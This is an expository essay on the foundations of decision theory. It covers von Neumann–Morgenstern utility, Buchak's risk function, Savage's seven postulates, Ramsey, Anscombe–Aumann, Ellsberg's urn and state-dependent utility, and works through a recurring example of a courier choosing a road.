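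John Weymark made the objection precise in 1991. The theorem provides a function whose expected value ranks the lotteries, but other functions rank them in the same way. For example, raising each lottery's expected utility to the power 3.1 keeps the lotteries in the same order but gives L about 0.5. The order stays the same because we average before applying the power, whereas we squared the courier's numbers for E, L and M before averaging, which changed his choice of road. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, cite Weymark for the point that any increasing transformation may arguably serve as a representation, if we set certain structural constraints aside. Expected utility is easier to work with because it is an average, but this doesn't make it a measure of welfare.

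Harsanyi replied that the axioms exclude the thrill or anxiety of gambling itself, so the utilities must reflect how important the outcomes are to the person. He is right that a courier who gives something up for suspense violates the axioms. But a courier who fits the caution account satisfies all of them, because his caution affects his choices exactly as a higher value for L would. Dietrich and List quote Harsanyi as naming two indicators of a person's utility, actual choices and expressions of satisfaction. These indicators conflict for the cautious courier, and Harsanyi's theorems use only the choices.

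The philosopher Hilary Greaves defends Harsanyi differently. Sen and Weymark assume that "welfare" already refers to a definite quantity, which utility may fail to match. If our ordinary talk of wellbeing leaves open which quantity we mean, we can choose the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale. This is a good reply where we have no other scale. But the courier's report and his choice between two-day packages suggest another one, which would lead the manager to treat the two men equally. To choose between the scales, she has to decide whether a man's caution about his own risks gives him a stronger claim to her help, a moral question that the axioms don't settle.

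### Buchak's separate measure of risk

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak keeps caution out of the utilities and gives it a function of its own. She values a gamble with a chance p of the better of two outcomes at

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

The risk function r rises from 0 to 1 as p does. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r(p) is below p, the agent gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. Suppose the courier's risk function is r(p) = p^3.1, so that r(0.8) is about 0.5. Since he is indifferent between L and an 80 per cent chance of E, his utility for L is now about 0.5, as he reported. Buchak has changed the meaning of "utility" to the value of an outcome to the agent, apart from his attitude to risk.

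When a gamble has more than two outcomes, we start with the utility of the worst and add each further gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. This rule allows for Allais's choices without appealing to regret. Let r(p) = p², and let nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2. Ticket 1 is worth 1 and ticket 2 is worth 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901, so the agent prefers ticket 1. Ticket 3 is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and ticket 4 is worth 2 × 0.10² = 0.02, so she prefers ticket 4. Quiggin had proposed a theory of the same form in 1982. Buchak adds the claim that people who choose this way can be rational.

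Unlike the caution account, Buchak's theory makes different predictions about gambles from expected utility theory. We could ask the courier what chance of E, with M otherwise, he would find as good as a coin toss between E and L. He will answer 90 per cent if he maximises expected utility with u(L) = 0.8, but about 83 per cent if he follows Buchak's formula with r(p) = p^3.1.

Suppose he answers 90 per cent, and all his other choices satisfy the four axioms too. Buchak's formula then fits him only if r(p) = p, and his utility for L is 0.8 again. So her theory supports his report of 0.5 only if he violates independence, and violating it exposes him to schemes like the one in which a ticket-holder paid to avoid her own later choice. If he satisfies independence, we still have to choose between the strength account and the caution account.

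### As if, or a state of mind?

Choosing between those accounts makes sense only if something in the courier makes them right or wrong. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic interpretation, on which utilities and degrees of belief are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent preferences. Okasha thinks the mentalistic interpretation is better for describing people, but that we need the behaviouristic one to say how they ought to choose.

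Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that a representation theorem doesn't reveal a state of mind, just as representing a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller doesn't make it one. Their main example is Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences don't change, so he still prefers the actions that keep Irene Adler safe, even though he now wants to put her in danger. The theorem yields the same probabilities and utilities as before, but they no longer describe what he believes and wants.

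A behaviourist may protest that this is impossible, because having certain desires just is having certain preferences. Meacham and Weisberg answer that the behaviourist's claim is a further assumption, not part of the theorem. They argue that the evidence is against it as a claim about real people, since experiments have found that people reliably make Allais's choices and sometimes have intransitive preferences. One could claim only that people come close to maximising expected utility, but rival theories describe people more accurately. Or one could claim that the numbers would describe people who satisfied the axioms, but nobody has evidence about such people.

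Alternatively, we can make it true by definition, so that the courier's utility for L is the number we get from his choices. But then anyone who has utilities maximises their expected value automatically, and it is pointless to tell him that he should. The definition also broadens "utility" beyond its usual meaning. Meacham and Weisberg mention people who will cross town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. We could say that they love a bargain on groceries, but if we treat every habit and impulse like this, utility is just whatever part of preference belief doesn't explain.

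The same gap affects the argument that a rational person maximises expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg's *Rejecting Representationalism*, a preprint of the same paper, describes Jones, who wants only to drink the fine whisky in front of him but pours it down the sink. A puritan who maximises expected utility could do the same. If rationality required only that some utility function fit Jones's behaviour, pouring the whisky away would be rational.

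The theorem is still useful if we draw only the weaker conclusion that people ought to choose as if they maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg argue that we then don't need the theorem, because the weaker conclusion only repeats that preferences should satisfy the axioms. From the courier's single answer about L, though, we could work out how he should rank lotteries he had never considered. This advice is no better justified than the axioms, but he could not easily have found it by looking at them. For this purpose u can be a mere device for keeping his preferences consistent, which fits Okasha's view of the normative case.

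### The case for mental states

Dietrich and List defend the mentalistic interpretation by comparing economics with physics. Physicists accept that electrons exist because their best theories require them, although nobody observes them directly. The best theories of economic choice contain functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs. If economics is a normal science, we should provisionally accept that these functions correspond to something real in the people who choose.

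They illustrate why this matters with an example of Sen's. A dinner guest offered a large, a medium and a small apple takes the medium one. When only the medium and small apples are available, he takes the small one. He may be following a rule of politeness, trying to win his host's approval, or acting on complicated preferences about apples in company. All these hypotheses fit his choices, but they lead us to expect different answers if we ask him about his reasons, and different behaviour elsewhere.

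The courier's case is similar. If people hesitate longer when an option is only slightly better, on the strength account he should take longer to choose between E and L than between L and M, while on the caution account he should take about as long over both choices. The times he takes would be evidence about s only if the assumption about hesitation is right.

But Dietrich and List's argument supports accepting as real only what the best theories contain. If Meacham and Weisberg are right that rivals of expected utility theory predict human choices better, we should accept the rivals' utility functions as the real ones, and the courier's function may assign 0.5 to L. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* also doesn't settle how choice relates to welfare, since its argument concerns economics as a science that explains behaviour.

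Dietrich and List identify mental states by the role they play. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that hypotheses about such roles reduce to hypotheses about dispositions to respond to inputs with outputs. If so, the strength and caution accounts differ only if they imply different responses from the courier to some input. Dietrich and List can accept this, because they count verbal reports as evidence. It is a problem only for someone who thinks the accounts could differ even if the courier would give the same answers and make the same choices under both.

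To settle the matter, a brain scan would need an assumption linking brain activity to strength of preference, just as the test of hesitation does. *The futile search for true utility* (2013) also gives reasons to doubt that economists should base their analyses on a neuro-psychological notion of utility. Dietrich and List reject the attempt to replace talk of preferences and beliefs with talk of brain processes.

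### Preference as a pattern of choice

Defenders of revealed preference theory hold that a preference is only a pattern in what someone chooses. Their critics reply that we can't even describe the pattern without appealing to beliefs. For example, whether the courier on the back road has turned down a 95 or a 50 per cent chance of arriving early depends on what he believes about the motorway. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) concedes that we need some facts about a person's mind to say which options they are choosing between. Thoma argues that once we have described the options as the person sees them, we can still treat the preference between them as a matter of behaviour.

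This concession seems to weaken her position only slightly in the courier's case. We need to know his beliefs to tell which gamble he turned down, but not how strongly he feels about L. Thoma (2021) goes further in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, arguing that even people who want to explain choices by everyday beliefs and desires should interpret the preferences in their models behaviourally.

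Critics also complain that such preferences explain nothing. If the courier's preference for the back road is just his pattern of taking it, we can't say that he takes it because he prefers it. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh, 2020) answers that a theory can explain choices by unifying them, without citing their causes. The number 0.8, for example, connects the courier's refusal of a 75 per cent gamble with his choices between many other lotteries. *The specter of revealed preference theory* (Beck, 2024) rejects three strategies for rehabilitating the theory.

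Even if Vredenburgh is right, her explanation is equally good on the strength account and the caution account. It would let us predict which road the courier takes, but the manager who has to choose between him and his colleague still wouldn't know which of them needs her help more.

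## Probability and utility from choices between acts: Savage's theorem

The courier's utility of 0.8 for arriving late (L) came from gambles between arriving early (E) and missing the delivery (M), with the odds stated. At the depot in the morning, nobody tells him the odds. He may think the motorway is likely to be open, but the lottery theorem gives him no reason to put a number on that opinion and no way to find one.

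One approach is to derive probabilities separately and then apply the lottery theorem. *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, a LessWrong post, describes difficulties with two such attempts. Cox's theorem derives the rules of probability from conditions on how plausible a person finds various statements, but it assumes that plausibility is a real number. Dutch book arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but the arguments seem to assume that this person already values bets by something like their expected utility. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage derived probabilities and utilities together from a single ranking of acts.

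### States, consequences and acts

Exactly one of Savage's states, the ways the world may be, is the true one. An event is a set of states, such as all the states in which the motorway is open. An act assigns a consequence, or result, to every state. The courier's two roads are two acts:

| | Motorway open | Motorway closed |
|---|---|---|
| Take the motorway | Early (E) | Missed (M) |
| Take the back road | Late (L) | Late (L) |

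The relation ≽ now ranks acts. It also ranks consequences if we treat each consequence as the act that gives it in every state. For example, we can treat L as the act of taking the back road, which gives L in every state.

We can learn very little from his choice between these two acts. If he takes the motorway and maximises expected utility, his probability for "open" is at least as high as his utility for L. A probability of 0.9 and a utility of 0.8 would fit, but so would 0.3 and 0.2. Savage's introductory example has the same limitation. A cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. He can break it into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer first, which leaves him a saucer to wash. If he uses the saucer, he may think the egg is probably rotten, or he may just not mind washing up. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision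 theory*, point out that when there are only finitely many events, a person's preferences usually constrain her probabilities and utilities without determining them. Savage therefore assumed that she can rank an enormous range of acts, most of which nobody will ever offer her.

### The seven postulates

We can write x[A]f for the act that gives consequence x if event A happens, and otherwise gives whatever f gives. A bet that gives x if A happens and y if it doesn't is then x[A]y.

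**P1.** The relation ≽ is complete and transitive over all acts. Savage mentions a method, due to W. Allen Wallis, for finding a person's ranking of a long list of acts. The person ranks the whole list, someone draws two acts from it at random, and the person gets the one they ranked higher.

Under **P2, the sure-thing principle**, if two acts have the same consequence on some event, their order doesn't depend on what that consequence is. Formally, x[A]f ≽ x[A]g if and only if y[A]f ≽ y[A]g. Suppose both roads cross a bridge, and the courier misses the delivery if the police have closed the bridge. He prefers the motorway. The company then decides to count a delivery held up at the bridge as late instead of missed. This improves both roads only in states where they give the same result, so he should still prefer the motorway. Allais's choices violate P2 as well as the independence axiom for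 lotteries, which P2 resembles except that it doesn't refer to probabilities.

P2 also lets us define what the courier prefers given an event A. We alter f and g only outside A, so that they agree there, and see which he prefers. By P2, it doesn't matter how we make them agree. Savage treats this as the preference the courier would have if he learned that A had happened. *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* suggests starting with such conditional preferences and adding axioms that link them, because anyone who chooses already knows something.

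**P3.** Learning something about the world doesn't change which consequences the courier prefers. Call an event null if he is indifferent between any two acts that differ only on that event. For any event A that isn't null, x ≽ y if and only if x[A]f ≽ y[A]f. If he prefers arriving early to arriving late, he must still prefer it supposing that it is raining. News about the weather may change which road he prefers, since it affects when he expects each road to get him there, but not which result he prefers. If he would rather be late on days when the customer sleeps in, we have to replace "early" with two consequences, "early, with the customer awake" and "early, with the customer asleep".

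*A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* points out an odd side effect of the definition of a null event. If the courier is indifferent between any two acts that differ only on A, we can't tell from his choices whether he is certain that A won't happen or doesn't care what he gets if it does.

**P4.** The prize doesn't affect which of two events he would rather bet on. Formally, if x ≻ y and x′ ≻ y′, then x[A]y ≽ x[B]y if and only if x′[A]y′ ≽ x′[B]y′. Suppose he would rather win a box of chocolates if the motorway is open than if the home team wins on Saturday. If the prize were a holiday, he should still prefer to bet on the motorway, since a better prize doesn't make the home team more likely to win.

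**P5.** At least one consequence is strictly better than another. Without this, there would be nothing to bet with.

**P6.** We can divide the states so finely that no single piece matters much. If f ≻ g, then for any consequence x there is a division of the states into finitely many events A₁, …, Aₙ such that x[Aᵢ]f ≻ g and f ≻ x[Aᵢ]g for every i. Let x be a fatal crash, and suppose the courier prefers the motorway. Thirty coin tosses have more than a billion possible sequences of heads and tails. P6 would hold here if he still preferred the motorway after we added a crash to it on any one of those sequences. If 30 tosses aren't enough for him, some larger number must be.

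**P7.** If the courier likes f no better than any consequence g might give him, he likes f no better than g. Formally, if f ≼ g(s) given A for every state s in A, then f ≼ g given A, and the same holds with ≽ in place of ≼. Suppose the motorway might get him there at any moment between 8.30 and 9.00, and he would rather have any of those arrival times for certain than take the back road. Then he should not prefer the back road to the motorway. P7 matters only for acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

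### From bets to probabilities

Savage begins with preferences between bets. The courier considers event A at least as likely as event B if he likes a bet that wins him a prize if A occurs at least as much as a bet that wins him the same prize if B occurs. Postulate P4 ensures that this comparison doesn't depend on the prize.

This ranking of events is complete and transitive. No event is less likely than one that can't happen, and the event containing all the states is more likely than one that can't happen. The ranking is also additive, meaning that if C can't happen together with A or with B, then A is at least as likely as B if and only if "A or C" is at least as likely as "B or C". This follows from P2. A bet on A and a bet on B both lose if C happens. If we change both bets so that they win if C happens, we make the same change to each on the same event, so by P2 their order stays the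 same.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti had proposed these properties in 1937 as axioms for "more probable than". They don't guarantee that a probability function agrees with the ranking. In 1959, Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg published a counterexample with only five states. Their ranking of the possible events has all these properties, but no probability function agrees with it.

The fine divisions of P6 fill the gap. Suppose one of ten lottery tickets will win, and the courier is indifferent about which one his prize is staked on. By the additive property, any nine of the tickets are as likely to include the winner as any other nine. The ten probabilities must be equal and add to 1, so each ticket has probability 0.1. On a morning when the radio has reported clear roads, he is indifferent between staking the prize on "the motorway is open" and staking it on nine of the tickets. His probability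 for "open" is therefore 0.9. Any probability function that fits his ranking must give each ticket 0.1 and "open" 0.9, so the number is unique.

If no set of tickets matches "open" exactly, we can use more tickets. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, show how to do this even when the states don't divide evenly into equally likely events. Suppose we divide the states into n equally likely events and a remainder that is less likely than any of them. If "open" is more likely than k of these events together but no more likely than k + 1 of them, its probability lies between k/(n + 1) and (k + 1)/n. With n = 1,000 and k = 900, the probability is between 0.899 and 0.901. As n grows, the two bounds converge to a single number.

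Savage still had to show that such divisions exist. He split an event into two parts and a small leftover, so that either part together with the leftover was at least as likely as the other part. He then split the leftover in the same way, and the new leftover was at most half as likely as the old one. After infinitely many steps, he joined the pieces into two halves. This requires that infinitely many events can always be joined into a single event, and Savage thought it peculiar to require this, since he didn't require his probabilities to add up over infinitely many events. Gaifman and Liu remove the requirement by dividing many leftovers at once, in a branching tree. Their result is only slightly weaker, because it guarantees that every event contains parts whose probabilities come as close as we like to half of its own, or any other fraction, while Savage's theorem guarantees a part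 with exactly that fraction.

A commenter on *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* objects to treating P6 as a requirement of rationality, because it describes how the world is structured and it would be bizarre to say the world ought to satisfy it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* likewise says that Savage's axioms include conditions nobody can seriously regard as requirements of rationality.

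A result of Gaifman and Liu weakens this objection somewhat. They show that if a person considers only finitely many states, satisfies P1 to P5, and has a likelihood ranking that fits some probability function, we can embed her preferences in a larger set that also satisfies P6. We could do this for the courier by adding coin tosses to his problem, and he loses nothing by considering them. But we can't extend the five-state ranking this way. The extended ranking would fit a probability function, so the five-state ranking would fit it too, and we know it fits none. Someone with that ranking could satisfy P1 to P5 only until we asked her to compare her five states with enough tosses of a coin, and it seems fair to ask her that if she has coins and can compare bets on them.

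### From probabilities to utilities

Once the courier has probabilities, every act with finitely many consequences gives him a lottery. For example, taking the motorway gives E with probability 0.9 and M with probability 0.1. Savage proved that two acts which give the same lottery are equally good, so the ranking of acts also ranks lotteries. He then showed that this ranking satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. P1 makes it complete and transitive, P2 leads to independence, and P6 leads to continuity.

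The remaining step uses the standard gamble, with tickets instead of stated odds. The courier is indifferent between L and a bet that gives him E if the winning ticket is one of eight out of ten, and M otherwise, so u(L) = 0.8. The motorway has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 and the back road has 0.8, so he takes the motorway.

Abdellaoui and Wakker call the route through lotteries a detour. Suppose an act gives the courier L on an event with probability 0.5, E on an event with probability 0.3 and M otherwise. We can find a smaller event inside the first with 80 per cent of its probability, and replace L with E on the smaller event and with M on the rest of the first. By P2, he is indifferent to this replacement whatever the act gives outside the first event. He now gets E with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 0.7, and M otherwise, so the act has an expected utility of 0.7.

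This proof uses two assumptions that are together weaker than P6. Abdellaoui and Wakker assume that there is no infinite sequence of separate, equally likely events that aren't null. They also assume that if improving an act's consequence on a whole event changes the act from worse than another act g to better than g, then improving it on some part of that event makes the act exactly as good as g. Their theorem therefore covers cases that Savage's excludes, such as one in which every event has a rational probability. As in Savage's theorem, the probability function is unique and the utility function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, at least if we assume that a consequence is worth the same in every state.

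P7 extends the result to acts with infinitely many consequences. In 1970, Peter Fishburn proved that Savage's postulates also imply an upper and a lower limit to utility. Unlimited utilities cause trouble. Suppose there are prizes with utilities 2, 4, 8 and so on without end. Somebody tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the courier gets the first prize if that takes one toss, the second if it takes two, and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected utility (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, …), so the total is infinite. If we improve the first prize, he should prefer the new gamble by P2 and P3. But both gambles have infinite expected utility, so the formula doesn't rank one above the other.

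Savage considered an argument that we could do without such acts. If we round the length of a human life to the nearest microsecond and assume that nobody lives for a thousand years, there are only finitely many possible lengths. He rejected the argument because it would also remove infinite sets from all of applied mathematics, where they are very useful. Gaifman and Liu reply that Savage's aim was philosophical, and that a theory of rational decision is adequate if it covers choices between finitely many options with finitely many consequences. Their reply seems right for someone who wants to know what the courier's 0.8 means.

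### Ramsey's halves and Anscombe and Aumann's wheel

Savage finds probabilities first and then uses them to measure utilities. Ramsey had measured utilities first, using the proposition he treated as a fair coin. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out his steps, which we can apply to the courier.

Let N be the proposition that the number of stars is even, and suppose the courier doesn't care whether N is true. If he is indifferent between "E if N, M otherwise" and "M if N, E otherwise", he must believe N to degree ½. We keep u(E) = 1 and u(M) = 0 as before. A result he likes exactly as much as "E if N, M otherwise" then has utility ½, and one he likes exactly as much as "E if N, the ½ result otherwise" has utility ¾. Repeated halving shows that the utility of L is between ¾ and 13/16, and we can continue until we are as close to 0.8 as we like.

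To measure a belief, Ramsey looks for results a, b and c such that the agent is indifferent between a for certain and "b if X, c otherwise". The degree of belief in X is then

(u(a) − u(c)) / (u(b) − u(c)).

If the courier likes taking the motorway as much as a result with utility 0.9, his degree of belief that the motorway is open is (0.9 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 0.9.

This method works only if suitable results exist, including one halfway between E and M, and it is hard to see why rationality would require that. To be useful, the formula must also give the same answer for all suitable choices of a, b and c, and Ramsey simply adds this as an axiom. Gaifman and Liu show by elementary algebra that the axiom is equivalent to assuming that the agent values such gambles by their expected utility. Savage's P2 and P4 don't assume expected utility in this way, so they are better premises for someone who doubts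 it.

In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann gave a shorter derivation by assuming that some chances are known. They distinguished a roulette wheel, whose chances everybody knows, from a horse race, about which people have only opinions. The simplest use of the idea is to measure the courier's opinion against the wheel. If he is indifferent between the motorway and a spin of the wheel that gives him E with a 90 per cent chance and M otherwise, his probability for "open" is 0.9.

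Their theorem needs more than a single comparison. An act now gives the courier a lottery in each state, such as a 30 per cent chance of E if the motorway is open and a 60 per cent chance of E if it is closed. We mix two acts by mixing their lotteries state by state, and require his ranking of all these acts to satisfy the four lottery axioms. The value of an act is then a sum with one term for each state. Set the value of getting E in both states to 1 and the value of getting M in both to 0, and suppose that changing M to E adds 0.9 if the motorway is open and 0.1 if it is closed. If he also ranks lotteries the same way in both states, we can read 0.9 and 0.1 as his probabilities. Two states are enough because the wheel supplies the fine divisions that Savage got from P6. Economists now use Anscombe and Aumann's framework more than Savage's when they want to weaken the theory.

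### Is the lottery theorem enough?

If one source of known chances is enough to measure every other belief, perhaps we don't need Savage's theorem. Writers on AI safety have debated this online. One of them said that the lottery theorem can't explain why we should expect agents to use probabilities, since it takes probabilities as inputs. He also thought this weakened the case for independence. Someone who violates independence may pay to throw a switch and pay again to throw it back, but she has to regard this as a waste only if she accepts the stated odds. If she thinks that throwing the switch changes the odds, she may be making a good bet. He compared the argument to "statistical arbitrage", trading that makes a profit only if the trader's probabilities are right, and cited the collapse of the investment fund Long-Term Capital Management in the 1990s.

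His opponent replied that only some of the chances need to be objective. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and is indifferent between a 60 per cent chance of A, with B otherwise, and "A if X, B if not". She then has a probability of 60 per cent for X, even if nobody knows the chance of X. The first writer agreed that this works for an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that chooses. But some systems act as if they did both without having separate parts, and for these, he said, we have no way to construct a lottery to which the agent assigns the odds we want.

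This last objection seems too strong. We can find out whether an agent treats ten outputs of a random number generator as equally likely without looking inside it, by checking whether it is indifferent about which of them carries a prize. But the first writer was right that the lottery theorem isn't enough. Calibration might give 60 per cent for X and only 20 per cent for "not X", even if the agent's ranking of lotteries with known chances satisfies all four axioms. To make the two numbers add up to 100 per cent, we need an assumption about acts whose outcomes have unknown chances, such as Savage's P2 or Anscombe and Aumann's extension of the lottery axioms to acts.

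### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961, Ellsberg argued that sensible people do have beliefs that fail to add up. A commenter on *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* gives a version with 300 balls in an urn. Exactly 100 are red, and the other 200 are green or blue in unknown proportions. Somebody will draw one ball, and there are four possible bets:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
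| Bet on red | prize | nothing | nothing |
| Bet on green | nothing | prize | nothing |
| Bet on red or blue | prize | nothing | prize |
| Bet on green or blue | nothing | prize | prize |

Many people would rather bet on red than on green, because they know that red has a chance of 1/3, while there may be no green balls. They would also rather bet on green or blue than on red or blue, because they know that green or blue has a chance of 2/3.

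No probability function P fits both preferences. The first requires that P(red) > P(green). The second requires that P(green) + P(blue) > P(red) + P(blue), and so P(green) > P(red). Changing the utilities can't remove the contradiction, because there are only two consequences and the argument assumes only that the prize is better than nothing. The preferences violate P2. The bets on red and on green both give nothing if the ball is blue. If we change that to the prize in both bets, we get the other pair, which P2 requires to be ordered the same way.

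Defenders of Savage regard these preferences as a mistake. Raiffa argued for this view by imagining that a fair coin toss decides which bet the person gets. Under one plan, she bets on red if the coin lands heads and on green or blue if it lands tails. Under the other, she bets on green if it lands heads and on red or blue if it lands tails. The first plan gives her the bet she prefers whichever way the coin lands, so it seems she should prefer that plan. But whatever the colour of the ball, each plan wins on exactly one side of the coin. If the ball is red, the first plan wins on heads and the second on tails. If it is green, the first wins on tails and the second on heads. If it is blue, both win on tails. Both plans therefore give her an even chance of the prize, and she has no reason to prefer either.

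She can answer that she objects to unknown odds, and that neither plan as a whole has unknown odds. To conclude that she should prefer a plan because she prefers its bet on each side of the coin is to apply the reasoning behind P2, which she rejects. She must then reject that reasoning for the coin as well as in the original choices. Many people will find this harder to accept, but it isn't a contradiction.

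She also faces a scheme like the one that exploited violations of independence. Suppose she holds a bet on green or blue. Somebody will tell her whether the ball is blue and, if it isn't, offer to exchange her bet for one on red. If she would accept, she has in effect a bet on red or blue, which she likes less, so she will pay a small fee now to prevent the offer. If she would refuse because she then prefers green, we can instead start her with a bet on red and offer to exchange it for one on green. If she would be indifferent, a small enough bribe will make her switch. As before, she can escape by making a plan and sticking to it. A commenter on the LessWrong post doubts that any argument of this type can establish P2, or that rational choice requires it.

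Many critics of Savage conclude that we should change the theory. Abdellaoui and Wakker describe how the economist Itzhak Gilboa replaced P2 and P4 in 1987 with an axiom that allows measures of belief that aren't additive. For example, we could give red a weight of 1/3, green and blue 1/6 each, "red or blue" 1/2 and "green or blue" 2/3. These weights fit both of the usual choices. The separate weights of green and blue sum to 1/3, which is 1/3 less than the weight of "green or blue", and this gap reflects how little the person knows about the proportions.

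*Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) argues that how people actually choose matters even if, as Savage's defenders can say, his postulates describe how people ought to choose. This is because Savage's case for the postulates relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. Facts could matter to P1, for example, because if the courier has no settled ranking of thousands of acts that he has never considered, we have nothing to derive his probabilities from, whatever he ought to prefer.

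Even a courier with a complete ranking may dislike unknown odds, as most people do with Ellsberg's urn. Suppose he values a prize on "open" like a known 70 per cent chance of the prize, and a prize on "closed" like a known 10 per cent chance. When the odds are known, he satisfies all four lottery axioms, and his utility for L is 0.8. He takes the back road because 0.7 is less than 0.8. An observer who assumes that he maximises expected utility will infer from his bets on "open" that he gives it a probability of 0.7. If she uses his bets on "closed" instead, she will infer that he gives "open" a probability of 0.9, and will wrongly expect him to take the motorway.

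## Why choices do not separate Savage's probabilities from his utilities

Savage's theorem gave the courier a probability of 0.9 for an open motorway and a utility of 0.8 for arriving late (L), on a scale from 0 for missing the delivery (M) to 1 for arriving early (E). These numbers are unique only if we assume that each result is worth as much to him when the motorway is closed as when it is open. But when the motorway is closed, the customer is often stuck in the same traffic, so the courier may care much less about when the parcel arrives. Decision theorists call a utility that varies with the state in this way state-dependent.

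Suppose we lower the courier's probability for "open" to 0.5, and multiply all his utilities by 1.8 when the motorway is open and by 0.2 when it is closed. The table compares this doubtful courier with the confident one from Savage's theorem.

| | Motorway open | Motorway closed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident courier's probabilities | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| His utilities on the motorway | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
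| His utilities on the back road | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Doubtful courier's probabilities | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| His utilities on the motorway | 1.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| His utilities on the back road | 1.44 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

They agree about every other act too. Any result x that an act gives if the motorway is open adds 0.9 × u(x) to the confident courier's expected utility and 0.5 × 1.8 × u(x) to the doubtful courier's, which is the same amount. The same holds if it is closed, since 0.1 = 0.5 × 0.2. In general, take an agent with probabilities p and utilities u, and let q be any other probability function that gives every state a positive probability. For each state s and act f,

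p(s) × u(f(s)) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(f(s)).

If we add this up over all states, the left side is the expected utility of f according to p and u. The right side is its expected utility according to q, with the utilities in each state multiplied by p(s)/q(s). Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, concludes that choices identify probability and utility only as a pair, and that we can't tell from choices which pair is correct. Baccelli (2021), in *Expected Utility in 3D*, points out that we could even give everyone who satisfies Savage's postulates the same probabilities and explain all their disagreements by their utilities.

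The lottery tickets used to measure the courier's probability don't help, because the doubtful courier is also indifferent between staking a prize on an open motorway and staking it on nine tickets out of ten. He gives the motorway a 0.5 chance of being open, and the prize E is worth 1.8 to him if it is open and 0.2 if it isn't. The bet on the motorway is therefore worth 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. The tickets win nine times in ten whatever happens on the road, and E is worth 1 on average, so they are also worth 0.9.

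Ramsey's fair coin has the same weakness. Baccelli observes that someone who is indifferent between betting on the proposition N and betting against it may still give N a probability of 1/3, if everything is worth 3/2 times as much to her when N is true and 3/4 times as much when it is false. Ramsey required that she not care whether N is true, but this helps only if the prizes are also worth the same to her either way, and we can't confirm that from her choices. Anscombe and Aumann's method gave 0.9 and 0.1 as the values of changing M to E in the two states, and these are probabilities only if the change matters equally in both.

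### What P3 and P4 exclude

Savage's postulates exclude some state-dependent utilities. Karni and Schmeidler (1991), in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, mention someone who prefers to carry an umbrella if it rains and not to carry one if it is sunny. She violates P3, which requires her to rank consequences the same way in every state.

Their main example is a man buying life insurance. He prefers more money to less whether he lives or dies, so he satisfies P3. But w dollars are worth w to him if he lives and only √w if he dies. Suppose he assigns probability 1/20 to an event F in which he lives, and 1/3 to an event G in which he dies. A bet that pays $100 is worth 100/20 = 5 to him if it is on F and 10/3 if it is on G, so he prefers to bet on F. A bet that pays $25 is worth 25/20 = 1.25 on F and 5/3 on G, so he prefers to bet on G. This violates P4, since the size of the prize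 affects which event he would rather bet on.

The doubtful courier satisfies both postulates. P3 requires only that consequences have the same order in every state, and multiplying all the utilities in a state by the same positive number keeps E above L and L above M. P4 also holds, because a bigger prize raises the value of a bet on "open" and a bet on "closed" in the same proportion. A stricter axiom wouldn't help. The confident and doubtful couriers rank acts the same way, so any axiom about that ranking is true of both or of neither.

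### Aumann's letter and Savage's reply

Aumann put the problem to Savage with an example in which almost anyone's utilities would depend on the state. *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann 1987) describes a man whose wife is gravely ill and has an even chance of surviving an operation. He would rather bet $100 on her survival than on a coin toss, because money would mean little to him without her. If $100 is worth three times as much to him when she is alive, he will like the bet on her survival as much as a 75 per cent chance of the money. Savage's method would then assign her survival a probability of 0.75, although he thinks the odds are even.

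Savage answered that his theory was a framework, and that it was acceptable to depart somewhat from ordinary language to make problems fit it. He said he wouldn't mind being hanged, so long as it did no damage to his health or reputation. In other words, a consequence should include everything the person cares about. He agreed that the difficulty was serious, but was prepared to accept it until something better came along.

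If we follow his advice, "$100 and my wife alive" and "$100 and my wife dead" are two consequences with two utilities, and the man's bet no longer makes him look optimistic. But to measure these utilities by Savage's method, we have to ask the man to rank an act that gives him "$100 and my wife alive" even if she dies.

### Acts that nobody could perform

A constant act gives the same consequence in every state. Savage's derivation of utilities needs a constant act for each consequence, although he doesn't list this among his postulates. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, find that this assumption conflicts with his own examples. In his omelette example, a cook can get a six-egg omelette if the sixth egg is good, so there must also be an act that gives him a six-egg omelette when that egg is rotten.

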